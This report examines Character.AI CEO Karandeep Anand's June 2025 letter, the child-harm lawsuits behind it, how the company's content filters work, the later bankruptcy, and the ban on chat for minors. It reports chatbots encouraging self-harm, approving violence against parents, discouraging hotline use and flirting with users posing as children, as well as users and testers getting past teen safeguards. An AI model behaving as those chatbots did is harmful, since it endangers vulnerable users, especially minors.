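# Karandeep Anand's June 2025 introductory letter as Character.AI CEO

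## What was the letter, and what led up to it?

Karandeep Anand's introductory letter is a short open note to the users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI-generated personas. Character.AI published it on 20 June 2025 with the announcement that Anand was its new chief executive; People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO* includes both texts. Anand promised users five product changes within 60 days, including a "less overbearing" content filter. At the time, the company was defending two lawsuits over harm to children.

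### The company and its Characters

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. At Google they had worked on LaMDA, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) meant for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release LaMDA publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Character.AI opened on the web about a year after they left Google, and a phone app followed in May 2023. This history comes from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in the first of the two lawsuits. The judge took it from the plaintiff's complaint, so it is one side's account.

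Character.AI calls its chatbot personas Characters. The company supplies some, and users create others by entering a name, a description and a definition. Users can keep their Characters private or let anyone chat with them. CNN (2025) found romantic partners, language tutors and Disney figures among them, as well as a "Therapist" described as licensed, with a disclaimer that it was not. Replies often include gestures and facial expressions, as in a story. Basic use is free, and a subscription costs $9.99 a month. By October 2024 the service had more than 20 million users and 18 million custom chatbots, according to VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024).

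The company's own language model writes a Character's replies, no matter who created the Character. The user's description steers the model, but it is unclear how much. Both lawsuits rely on the model's role, with the families arguing that a harmful reply is the company's product and not something another user posted.

On 2 August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its language model. Google also rehired Shazeer, the chief executive, and De Freitas, the president. According to Contrary Research, about 30 other employees went with them. Dominic Perella, the general counsel, became interim chief executive. The first lawsuit followed less than three months later.

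### Two lawsuits and the company's response

In late October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of heavy use of Character.AI. Garcia alleges that the defendants knowingly designed and marketed a predatory product to children. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group on her side, her evidence includes a chatbot posing as a licensed therapist, sexualised conversations, and encouragement of suicidal thoughts. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to Tech Policy Press, she asked for damages, a jury trial, and court orders that would limit the use of minors' data in training AI models, require filtering of harmful content, and make the company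 warn families that the service is unsuitable for minors.

The company responded with condolences and a blog post on safety, dated 23 October. It wrote that it had recently added a suicide-prevention pop-up and would change its models for minors. It had also removed a group of Characters that it judged to break its rules, and users lost their chat histories with them. Many users were furious. VentureBeat quoted one Reddit user who complained that the company had banned every theme not "child-friendly" on a site "never really meant for kids". Some asked for a separate, stricter product for under-18s so that adults could have a looser one. Perella was therefore under pressure both to make the product safer and to restrict it less. Anand's letter addressed the complaint about over-restriction eight months later.

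On 9 December two Texas families jointly sued the same five defendants on behalf of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. The families' lawyers allege in Bergman and Jain's *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) that a chatbot told the boy that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online. They also allege that chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family and church, that the service exposed the girl to sexual content, and that the company collected data from children under 13 without their parents' verifiable consent.

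The Texas families asked for more than Garcia had. They wanted the court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects, and to make it delete models trained on improperly obtained data. They argued that the shutdown would have to cover adults too, because the company had no reliable way to tell who was a minor.

Three days later Character.AI announced a larger package for teenagers. Together with the October pop-up and a tool for parents that followed in March 2025, it came to six measures:

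- The pop-up appears when a user types certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, and directs the user to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline.
- Users under 18 get a separate, more restrictive version of the chat model. CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* quoted the company as saying that the limits were tightest on romantic content.
- Teenagers can no longer edit a chatbot's replies. Editing had let users write in material that the service might otherwise block, as The Verge explained in *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.
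- A notice appears after an hour-long session. Adults can adjust it, and teenagers have less control over it.
- More detailed disclaimers remind users that a Character is not a real person. They replace an older line saying that everything Characters say is made up.
- A weekly email tells parents how long their teenager spends on the service each day on average, which Characters the teenager talks to most, and for how long. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported its launch on 25 March.

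The email contains no chat logs, and the teenager chooses whether to share it, according to Waters (2025), in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*. The parents in both lawsuits said they had not known that their children used Character.AI at all, as Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) noted. A tool that requires the child's consent does little for parents who don't know their child uses the app.

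### How the filter and the under-18 model work

Character.AI limits what its chatbots write in two ways, and it helps to keep them apart, since Anand's promise concerned the filter.

The company can train the model itself to avoid unwanted replies. A language model builds a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and developers can shift those likelihoods with further training on examples of wanted and unwanted replies. With enough of this training, the model will tend to steer a romantic scene with a teenager somewhere else. But a persistent user may still get the unwanted reply, and the company told CBS News that bad replies often come from users who are trying to provoke them. Letting users edit the model's replies made this easier. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a user who rewrote one reply to be explicit made the next one more likely to be explicit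 too.

The filter is meant to catch what training misses. It uses classifiers, which are programs that score a message for categories such as sexual content or self-harm. If a score passes a threshold, the service blocks or replaces the message. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.9 for adults and 0.6 for teenagers, a love scene that scored 0.7 would reach adults but not teenagers. The company says in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* that the under-18 model has "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the adult one. The company also gave teenagers a narrower set of Characters.

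Making any such threshold stricter lets less harmful text through (fewer false negatives) but blocks more harmless text (more false positives). To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs a more accurate classifier, for instance one that processes enough of the story to tell a murder mystery from a threat. This is probably harder for Character.AI, whose users come for fiction full of violence and romance, than for the maker of an office assistant. Perella told Axios in December 2024 that models in this business should be "fun to talk to" and that the company wanted the platform to be "engaging and safe".

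All the protections aimed at teenagers also depended on the age that users reported at sign-up. The minimum was 13, or 16 in the European Union. The only safeguard that the company described to CBS News was a block on trying again after failing the age question. CNN reported that the company was still not asking for proof of birthdate in July 2025. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth therefore got the adult model and the adult filter. The younger child in the Texas case was 11, below the minimum age.

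### The court's ruling of May 2025

In January 2025 the defendants in the Florida case asked the court to dismiss it, mainly on free-speech grounds, Futurism reported. A motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if the alleged facts were true. Judge Anne Conway therefore assumed Garcia's allegations were true and did not rule on whether they were. Her order, signed on 20 May and filed the next day, let nearly all of the case go forward.

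Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared Characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which enjoy protection. Conway answered that they had not explained how a chatbot resembles these, or why "words strung together by an LLM" express something, as speech does. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a decision left to a language model still reflects a human being's expressive choice.

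The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply to it. Conway ruled that Garcia could bring a product claim over the design of the app but not over the content of the conversations, because courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. The design choices Conway listed were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, had Characters that imitated human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. This was arguably the more important half of the ruling for a company about to loosen its filter, because a jury might treat weak age checks and content controls as product defects.

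Google stayed in the case because Garcia had alleged enough about its technology and computing support. Conway also declined to dismiss the founders from the case for the time being, though they could renew their objection that a Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia lost her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at her son and not at her. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request.

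Character Technologies immediately asked for permission to appeal. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request and, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". It feared that the ruling would otherwise stand for years before a higher court reviewed it. The analysis is short for so large a question, though Conway partly blamed the defendants for not developing their comparisons. The dispute ended early because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle the lawsuits, according to Law360.

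### The appointment

Conway had given the defendants until 10 June 2025 to answer Garcia's complaint. Character.AI named Anand chief executive on 20 June, ten days after that deadline (Ellis, 2025, *Character.AI Appoints Karandeep Anand as New CEO*).

Anand had spent 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, leaving Meta as vice president and head of business products. Anand then became president of Brex, a financial technology company.

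According to the company's announcement, Anand had already been a board adviser to Character.AI for nine months, with a key role in shaping product strategy and user experience. Counting back from June 2025, he started around September 2024, shortly after the founders left and before Garcia sued, so he was an adviser when both lawsuits were filed and when the safety measures followed. Perella, the lawyer who had run the company during the litigation, stayed on as chief legal officer and senior vice president of global affairs. Anand, whose background was in building products, took over a company of about 70 people.

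## What did the letter promise, and what did it leave out?

Anand's letter is about 400 words long and cheerful throughout. It opens with Anand claiming to be a "big fan of the product" and to know "how deep a connection" users feel to their Characters. The second remark is awkward coming from Character.AI, because a 14-year-old's deep connection to chatbots was at the centre of Garcia's lawsuit. Anand then gives "a few examples" of what users would get in the next 60 days, that is, by 19 August 2025. People Matters reprinted the full list.

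### The five promises

Anand first promised to improve memory and "overall model quality", which the research team would do by "refining open source models". These are more precisely called open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so other companies can run the models and adapt them with further training (post-training). The promise also signaled a change in strategy, since Character.AI had started out with its own language model. Futurism reported that Anand later told Wired the company had given up its founders' ambition to build artificial general intelligence and relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama.

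Users had good reason to complain about memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long role-play, early events fall outside that window, and the Character loses track of details such as a name or a wedding date. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, attributes some of their frustration to this limit.

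The "less overbearing" filter came next on the list. Anand then promised better tags and search to help users find newer Characters among the millions on the service, followed by more control over Characters, including a way to archive them without deleting them.

Anand's last promise was to be more open about what the company allows when users create a Character, to prevent "shadowbans". The company shadowbans a Character when it hides or restricts it without telling the creator. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found people complaining about shadowbans and deleted Characters, and often saying that they did not understand the rules. With this promise, Anand offered to explain those rules but not to relax them.

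The checks on new Characters were also fairly crude. A creator has to enter only a name and a greeting, and the Character is public by default, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the service. The researchers confirmed that a basic keyword check blocks slurs and profanity, but they still came across a Character described as a "pedophile", which they reported to the company. Clearer rules would help honest creators but would not fix a check that misses such a word.

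Beyond the five items, Anand wrote that Characters would soon "jump off the page" in audio and video, and committed to launching "all of that this summer". Some of these features were already live, including a video generator released in June. According to CNN, users immediately tried to make fake videos of Elon Musk and other public figures with it, but failed. Anand told CNN that the company had spent a long time red-teaming the tool (attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses) so that nobody could use it for deepfakes or bullying. He did not mention this testing in the letter.

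Most of these promises are hard to check because Anand gave no figure for how much memory would improve or how often the filter would block harmless text. Archiving is the exception, since users can see whether they have an archive button.

### What Anand did not mention

Anand doesn't mention minors, parents, age checks or the lawsuits anywhere in the letter. His only statement about safety is in brackets, in the promise about the filter: "We care deeply about user safety and always will." This works as a concession, because the next sentence starts with "But" and he spends the rest of the parenthesis complaining about harmless text that the app blocks by mistake.

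Teenagers already had separate, stricter settings, but Anand also did not say whether the filter would loosen for everyone or only for adults. A 15-year-old who read the letter had no reason to think the promise excluded teenagers.

Anand also promised twice to make the service more "immersive". Some of the company's recent safety measures, such as the hourly notice and the disclaimers, work by breaking immersion. It is possible to have both, but Anand did not explain how the company would do it.

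Anand said more about safety in an interview that CNN published on 3 July, two weeks after the letter, describing the company as "doubling down on entertainment, doubling down on trust and safety". Anand was confident in the improvements made since the previous year, but said the company could "never let the guard off" and was still working to protect young users in particular. In CNN's account, Anand named no new safeguard for them.

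In the interview, Anand also says that he and his five-year-old daughter, who is eight years below the minimum age, open Character.AI together after school so that she can tell her favourite Characters about her day. Having a parent next to her is a real safeguard that the children in the lawsuits did not have. It is still a surprising story for the chief executive to tell while the company was defending a case about an 11-year-old.

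### What loosening a filter involves

Anand told CNN that the filter might block harmless text, such as mentions of blood in "vampire fan fiction role play", a genre he enjoys. The company could allow such text in two ways, which have very different side effects.

In an example with invented numbers, a filter screens 10,000 messages, of which 9,800 are harmless and 200 are harmful, and blocks every message that scores at or above its threshold.

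| Filter (invented numbers) | Harmless messages blocked (false positives) | Harmful messages let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, threshold 0.6 | 490 | 20 |
| Old classifier, threshold 0.8 | 196 | 50 |
| Classifier that reads context better | 196 | 16 |

The easy way to make the filter less strict is to raise its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. A vampire scene that scores 0.7 then reaches the user, and the filter blocks 294 fewer harmless messages. But a message that scores 0.7 because somebody is hinting at self-harm also gets through, and 30 more harmful messages reach users. The company can't set a threshold that allows the first message and blocks the second, because the classifier gives both the same score.

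The harder way is to build a classifier that can distinguish the two messages. "There is blood on my sleeve" might come from a vampire character in a role-play or from a teenager who has just described a terrible day at school. A classifier that processes only that line has to give both the same score. If it also processes the previous 20 messages, it might score the vampire's message at 0.2 and the teenager's at 0.9. Both kinds of error can then fall together, as in the last row.

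The first row also helps explain why users were so annoyed. This filter passes 95% of harmless messages, but because harmful messages are rare, 490 of the 670 messages it blocks are harmless, or almost three in four. Users could be right that the filter mostly blocks harmless messages even if it is fairly good.

CNN reported that Anand wanted to update the model to understand context better while balancing the need for safety. This is the harder approach, and the letter didn't commit to it or to any other method. Even with a better classifier, the company still has to choose a threshold, which determines whether the improvement goes toward blocking less harmless text, catching more harmful text, or some of each. The phrase "less overbearing" covers only the first of these.

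Context can mislead a classifier, too. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Futurism found many Characters devoted to suicide shortly after Garcia sued. Their descriptions often advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the role-plays romanticised suicide. When the reporters told one Character that they wanted human help, its replies discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. A classifier that relied heavily on the Character's description might have labelled that conversation safe.

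*AI Companions Decoded*, a risk assessment by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also reported that testers could easily get round Character.AI's protections for teenagers. In it, Nina Vasan, a doctor who directs Stanford Brainstorm, said that children should not use AI companions until there are stronger safeguards. The filter therefore seems to have been both too strict and too lax. That suggests the main problem was the quality of the classifier, and a higher threshold for blocking content would have made the filter even more lax.

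### Did the complaints come from the lawsuits?

Users were complaining about Character.AI's filter before the families sued, so the dates only partly support reading the filter promise as an answer to the restrictions the company brought in after the lawsuits. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* collected complaints about the filter from Reddit users. The 404 Media archive dates the article to 25 June 2024, four months before Garcia's lawsuit and almost exactly a year before the letter.

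Many of the complaints would have fitted Anand's list. One user, aged 28, chatted with several versions of Astarion, a character from the video game Baldur's Gate. She said that around 22 June they had become interchangeable and could remember only one or two messages. Another user wrote that the filter "keeps getting in the way" even though they didn't use the site for "spicy things". Their Character, from the game Street Fighter, would no longer fight. A third user found the filter boring because "not every story is sparkles and fun".

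The company told 404 Media that it had not made "any major changes", though some users might have been included in a test of small ones, and that it would never support pornographic content. It is hard to know what had happened. If a Character won't fight, the cause may be the filter or a change to the underlying model, and users can't easily tell which. People who post on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical users. But the article shows that users were unhappy with both the filter and the memory well before any family sued.

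The lawsuits probably made an old grievance worse, as the anger over the October 2024 changes suggests. The grievance still appeared in research after the letter. *Technically Love* quotes a user who complained that the filter would sometimes delete a scene for "going to the bedroom together". Such posts often came with recommendations for services with looser moderation, which gave Character.AI a commercial reason to act regardless of what the courts did.

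Some of the people asking for a looser filter were young. Many participants in the study *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* said the restrictions blocked legitimate fantasy and creative play. One wanted to describe "scars and wounds" for realism, and another wanted to tear a character in two and get a detailed description of the result. The study also found that young users sometimes look for upsetting stories because they want to be moved. The company could reasonably judge a gory scene "perfectly harmless", in Anand's phrase, for the 28-year-old Astarion fan and still not want to show it to a 13-year-old.

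### How much to make of the silence

In the first coverage, People Matters introduced Character.AI as popular with "Gen Z audiences" and printed the letter without mentioning the lawsuits. Ellis, writing the day after the announcement, described the filter promise as "adjustments to user safety filters" and did not mention minors. CNN, however, reported the promise alongside the lawsuits and the lack of age verification.

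The letter was arguably about things users had asked for, not child safety. Users had been asking for a better filter since at least the previous summer. Wang (2025), in *Character.AI's New CEO Shares Key Developments in First 60 Days*, likewise describes the priorities as a response to user feedback. The company had announced its safety measures separately. Lawyers also routinely tell executives not to discuss a pending case. Anand did talk about young users in a CNN interview two weeks later.

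The argument against treating this as an ordinary product complaint is that the families were suing over what the service had shown to children. Anand's letter, whose readers included teenagers, made blocking less of that material one of its five promises. A month earlier, Judge Conway had let Garcia's product claim go ahead over design choices that included missing age checks and content controls.

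The letter doesn't mention the lawsuits, but that probably means little, since almost any company would have kept quiet about them. Its failure to say who would get the looser filter is harder to excuse. Anand could have added one line saying that the stricter settings for teenagers would stay. That would have revealed nothing new to the plaintiffs, because the company had announced those settings six months earlier.

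## Were the five promises kept, and did the changes last?

Anand's 60 days ended on 19 August 2025. Three days later, Wang summarised a progress report from the company's blog, and a community update on Reddit that month contained much of the same information. Together, the report and the update list something new for each of the five promises, so on a generous reading Anand met the deadline. There is much less evidence that the changes worked, and free users had lost some of them by May 2026.

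### What the company shipped

Character.AI users can switch between several versions of the chat model, which the company calls chat styles. The main new feature in August was a free style called PipSqueak. RoboRhythms' *Character AI’s August 2025 Update Adds PipSqueak, Filter Tweaks, and New Tools* (2025) describes it as a lighter version of another style, DeepSqueak. In the table below, the information on what shipped comes from Wang and the community update, and most of the limits come from TechIssuesToday (2025), a consumer technology site.

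| Promise | What shipped by late August 2025 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Better memory and model quality | PipSqueak, which the company said had better memory and role-play | Too expensive to offer everyone at once; it vanished for some users without notice |
| A less overbearing filter | Retraining to recognise fiction; a chat style called Soft Launch became permanent for adults | No figures for how often the filter made mistakes |
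| Better tags and search | Search filters for followed creators, languages and tags | Mobile app only |
| More control over Characters | An archive that hides a Character without deleting it | Apparently mobile only at first |
| More openness about what the company allows | A "restricted" label on Characters that break the rules | Some creators found the label on previously approved Characters, with no clear explanation |

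Archiving is the promise that Anand kept most plainly, though TechIssuesToday's writer thought such basic features should have existed "from day one".

The "restricted" label only partly keeps Anand's promises. It ends the secrecy of shadowbans but doesn't explain the rules, which he had also promised to do. If a Character that was fine last month gets the label, its creator still has to guess why.

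TechIssuesToday described Soft Launch as part of the filter changes and said it survived because of "heavy community pressure", so it was apparently a less restricted style. Limiting it to adults partly answers a question the letter left open. Neither Wang nor TechIssuesToday reports whether the retrained filter also applied to teenagers.

The company delivered on the audio and video features too. Wang lists the video generator AvatarFX, interactive stories called Scenes, and a social feed. Creators could also record introductory videos for their Characters. That same summer, the company also introduced advertising, which Anand had not mentioned in the letter.

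### Did the changes work?

Neither account of the August update gives an error rate for the filter, before or after the retraining, and the company does not seem to have published one. Without those figures, users can't tell whether the filter became more accurate or only more lenient. Retraining a classifier to recognise fiction is the harder approach that Anand had described to CNN, but to users it looks the same as raising the threshold for blocking messages. They notice when the filter blocks a harmless message but rarely when it misses a harmful one.

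The company could have settled the question fairly easily by running the old and new filters on the same sample of messages, having people judge which messages were harmful, and publishing each filter's error rate, with separate figures for adults and teenagers. It probably already had a suitable sample, because training a classifier normally requires labelled examples.

Memory is even easier to test. A tester can give a Character a name to remember, continue the story for 200 messages and then ask for the name. The August accounts contain no such result either.

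The company did publicise engagement. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarises a company post claiming that its adapted models had significantly increased it. The company had used feedback from its users to tune the models for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence. Higher engagement isn't obviously good news for a company facing Garcia's lawsuit. It might mean that the models had improved, or that users were sending extra messages to remind a Character of things it had forgotten.

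According to TechIssuesToday, some users were pleased that the company was finally dealing with old complaints, while others asked why it had taken so long.

### What happened to the promises in 2026

The company returned to memory on 24 April 2026, when it introduced Story Memory, a page where users write down backstory and rules that a Character should always remember. Three days later it let users pin individual messages there. The service presumably adds this text to the model's input before each reply, so it stays in the context window however long the story gets. This is a sensible fix, though users have to decide what is worth remembering.

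A new model, PipSqueak 2, arrived in the same month. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update* (2026) reported that free users would get it, while DeepSqueak remained for subscribers. Lorebook, another new tool, was for people who build detailed fictional worlds. According to RoboRhythms' *Every Change in the Character AI New Update Is a Cost Cut* (2026), it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the service looks up the notes relevant to the current scene and gives the model only those. RoboRhythms dismisses Lorebook as a saving "disguised as a creative tool". It could easily be both, because a model that processes less irrelevant text is cheaper to run and may stick to the story better.

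On 28 April, the company made PipSqueak 2 the default for everyone and began to withdraw older styles. RoboRhythms' *How to Fix Character AI Pipsqueak 2* (2026) lists Roar, Dynamic and Pawly among those withdrawn immediately, and Soft Launch among four that moved to a menu of legacy models until 8 May. In its article on cost cuts, however, RoboRhythms wrote that the company had put Soft Launch behind the $9.99 subscription. The company may have done one and then the other, but RoboRhythms is not a strong source for either. By either account, free adult users lost a supposedly permanent style in under nine months.

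The company also limited free use by extending a cap of 400 "swipes" a day to more regions, according to the same article. Each swipe makes the model write a different version of its last reply.

404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described the reaction in May 2026. ("Enshittification" is slang for a service getting worse as its owner tries to make more money.) The reporter had never seen a community "so uniformly upset". An official feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 had drawn 1,000 comments, almost all negative, and the top one called the model "way over dramatic". One user told 404 Media that the model felt generic and tended to narrate action without joining the dialogue. Users were also angry about ads, usage limits, age checks and the promotion of a video feature.

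404 Media also reported new filters and content restrictions. This is the clearest sign that the company had moved away from the letter, since it had promised the previous summer to interrupt fiction less. Without error rates, it is impossible to say whether the filter was now stricter than before Anand arrived. 404 Media quoted no complaints about search filters or archiving, so those two changes may well have lasted.

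Reddit posts show how strongly people felt, but they are weak evidence of how many felt that way. A thousand comments is not many for a service with millions of users, and contented users have no reason to join a forum called Characterai_rebellion. Reddit users had also been complaining since at least June 2024, long before PipSqueak 2 existed.

But the company apparently thought the complaint about dialogue had some merit. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that by mid-May it had released PipSqueak 2 Yap, a temporary model with more dialogue and lighter narration, and planned to put its best parts into the main model.

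PipSqueak 3 followed on 28 September. The company wrote in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026) that the model "keeps better track of your chat" than PipSqueak 2, but again gave no measurement. It also released ShortSqueak, which writes brief replies, for users who missed the early chat styles. This time the company kept PipSqueak 2 as a legacy option. Both new models were free and messaging stayed unlimited. A new $4.99 monthly plan offered fewer ads, less "slow mode" at busy times and extra memory pins, while the full subscription included the "complete memory suite". Users now had to pay for some of the better memory that Anand had promised to everyone.

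### Why the company was short of money

Colin Adams, Anand's successor as chief executive, described the company's finances in an October 2026 declaration to the bankruptcy court. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed the figures. The table converts the 2026 totals into monthly averages. "Compute" is the processing power that AI models need.

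| Item | Million dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Compute, 2025 | 10 |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | about 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Highest revenue from all sources, including ads | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

The best month's revenue would not have covered even the average compute bill in any of these periods. Very few users paid. At $9.99 each, the record subscription revenue corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or between 1% and 2% of the 20 million users reported in 2024. In some months, subscriptions brought in less than $1 million.

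A chatbot company also spends more to serve free users than a website of mostly static pages does, because its model has to compute every reply. Each reply tends to cost more as the model processes more of the conversation. Anand's first promise therefore put pressure on the budget, since better memory usually means processing more text and most users pay nothing. In August 2025, the company was already describing PipSqueak as its most expensive model for free users, and it could not yet give it to all of them.

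The company cut its costs a lot. Its average monthly spending on compute fell by about half between 2024 and 2026. Adams attributed the savings to cheaper chips, a smaller staff, and "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models". Adapting somebody else's open-weight model avoids most of the expense of training a large one from scratch, although the company still pays to generate every reply.

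Anand had announced this same change in the letter as the way to better memory and quality, but in court it was described as a way to save money. Both descriptions can be true, and open-weight models may well have been better than anything a company of about 70 people could train alone. Still, users who read the letter would not have guessed that the company was also trying to spend less on them. Anand was franker with Wired that August about giving up the founders' ambitions.

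Cost probably explains most of what angered users in 2026. Running fewer models is usually cheaper, because each one needs chips set aside for it even when few people use it. Caps on swipes reduce the number of replies, and ads bring in some money from people who don't subscribe. But RoboRhythms goes too far in calling every change a cost cut. 404 Media also blamed growing regulation of AI apps, which better explains the age checks and content restrictions.

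Legal costs added to the company's financial problems. Character.AI and Google settled with the families in January 2026 without admitting liability or disclosing the terms. Pennsylvania was also suing over Characters that had claimed to be licensed medical professionals. Koebler reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs for its failure, but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The figures support this. If revenue in August 2026 was, say, $3 million, then everything other than compute and staff cost roughly $2 million that month, well below the compute bill.

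### Anand's departure and the bankruptcy

On 18 September 2026 Disney named Anand its first company-wide chief technology officer, starting on 2 October, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). A year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over the unauthorised use of Disney characters, and Character.AI removed them. Four months after the revolt on Reddit, Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, praised Anand's "sharp instincts for what fans actually want".

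On 12 October, ten days after Anand's start date at Disney, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned users that it would close the service if nobody made an acceptable offer to keep it running. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Adams told the court that many employees had already left because they doubted the company would survive.

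Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) described the licence as non-exclusive and perpetual. Disney could use the technology indefinitely, but so could others, and Disney would not have to run the chatbot service. Google's 2024 licence deal had been worth $2.7 billion. It is not clear whether Anand's move was related to Disney's bid.

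The service still needed a buyer. On 4 November the court approved rules for an auction (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December the company named the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million for the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models. Disney's licence went ahead at the original $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. The winning bid for the service equals about four months of losses at the August rate, so free users will probably see more ads and tighter limits under the new owner.

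## How did the treatment of under-18 users change after the letter?

When the 60 days in Anand's letter ended on 19 August 2025, teenagers could still talk to Characters for as long as they liked. Fourteen weeks later, Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for all users it believed were under 18. This change was much bigger than any of the five in the letter, and Anand had given no hint of it there.

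### Pressure from regulators, parents and testers

On 18 August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a rival tool for building chatbots. PPC Land reported that Paxton suspected them of breaking state privacy law and of misleading children with AI-generated mental health services. A week later, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies, including Character Technologies.

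Meta's conduct prompted that letter. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had approved chatbots engaging in sexualised role-play with children as young as eight. The letter is therefore weak evidence about Character.AI's own conduct, but it put the company on notice. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* quotes the attorneys general as writing that companies that benefit from children's engagement have a legal obligation to them "as consumers". State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so they could act on that theory without a new law on chatbots.

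In September, two advocacy groups published a test of Character.AI. Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action (2025), working with the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 chatbots through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report* gives the registered ages as 13 to 17, while Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots* reports that the researchers posed as 12- to 15-year-olds. Both could be right, since a 12-year-old has to give a false age to sign up.

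The total does not measure the filter's error rate, because the researchers used their own definition of harm, which included manipulation and racism as well as sexual content. An ordinary teenager might also steer conversations differently. But nearly 300 of the cases involved sexual exploitation, with adult personas pursuing romance or simulating sex with a supposed child. Those cases are hard to dismiss, because these accounts should have had the under-18 model, and the company had told CBS News that its limits for teenagers were tightest on romantic content.

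Parents in Colorado and other states had also filed cases similar to Garcia's (Dupré, *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was asking seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, how their chatbots affect children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

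Nolan also describes an investigation that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published in October. An adult reporter told a Character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and the chatbot kept flirting with her. Users had more than 3,000 conversations with the Character before the company removed it.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, 131 days after Anand's letter, the company announced that minors could now chat for at most two hours a day and that it would gradually lower that limit to zero by 25 November.

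Anand told TIME that users averaged 70 to 80 minutes a day on the service, so the first step, a two-hour cap, would have affected only the heavier users. The final step was much more severe. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the company would lose about 10% of its 20 million users as a result.

The company's explanation also went beyond Anand's June letter. In the press release that SiliconANGLE quotes, the company wrote that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The letter had treated safety as a matter for the filter, which can block explicit sentences. If the danger is that a lonely 14-year-old spends five hours a day with a Character whose every line is harmless, improving the classifier would not remove it.

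The company replaced chat for teenagers with tools for making videos, stories and streams with Characters. According to a TechCrunch report that Creative Collaboration reposted, Anand argued that open-ended chat, in which the AI acts as a conversational partner or friend, was risky for children and didn't fit the company's vision. With the replacement tools, teenagers write prompts to build stories or generate pictures, and the AI is supposed to be more of a creative instrument.

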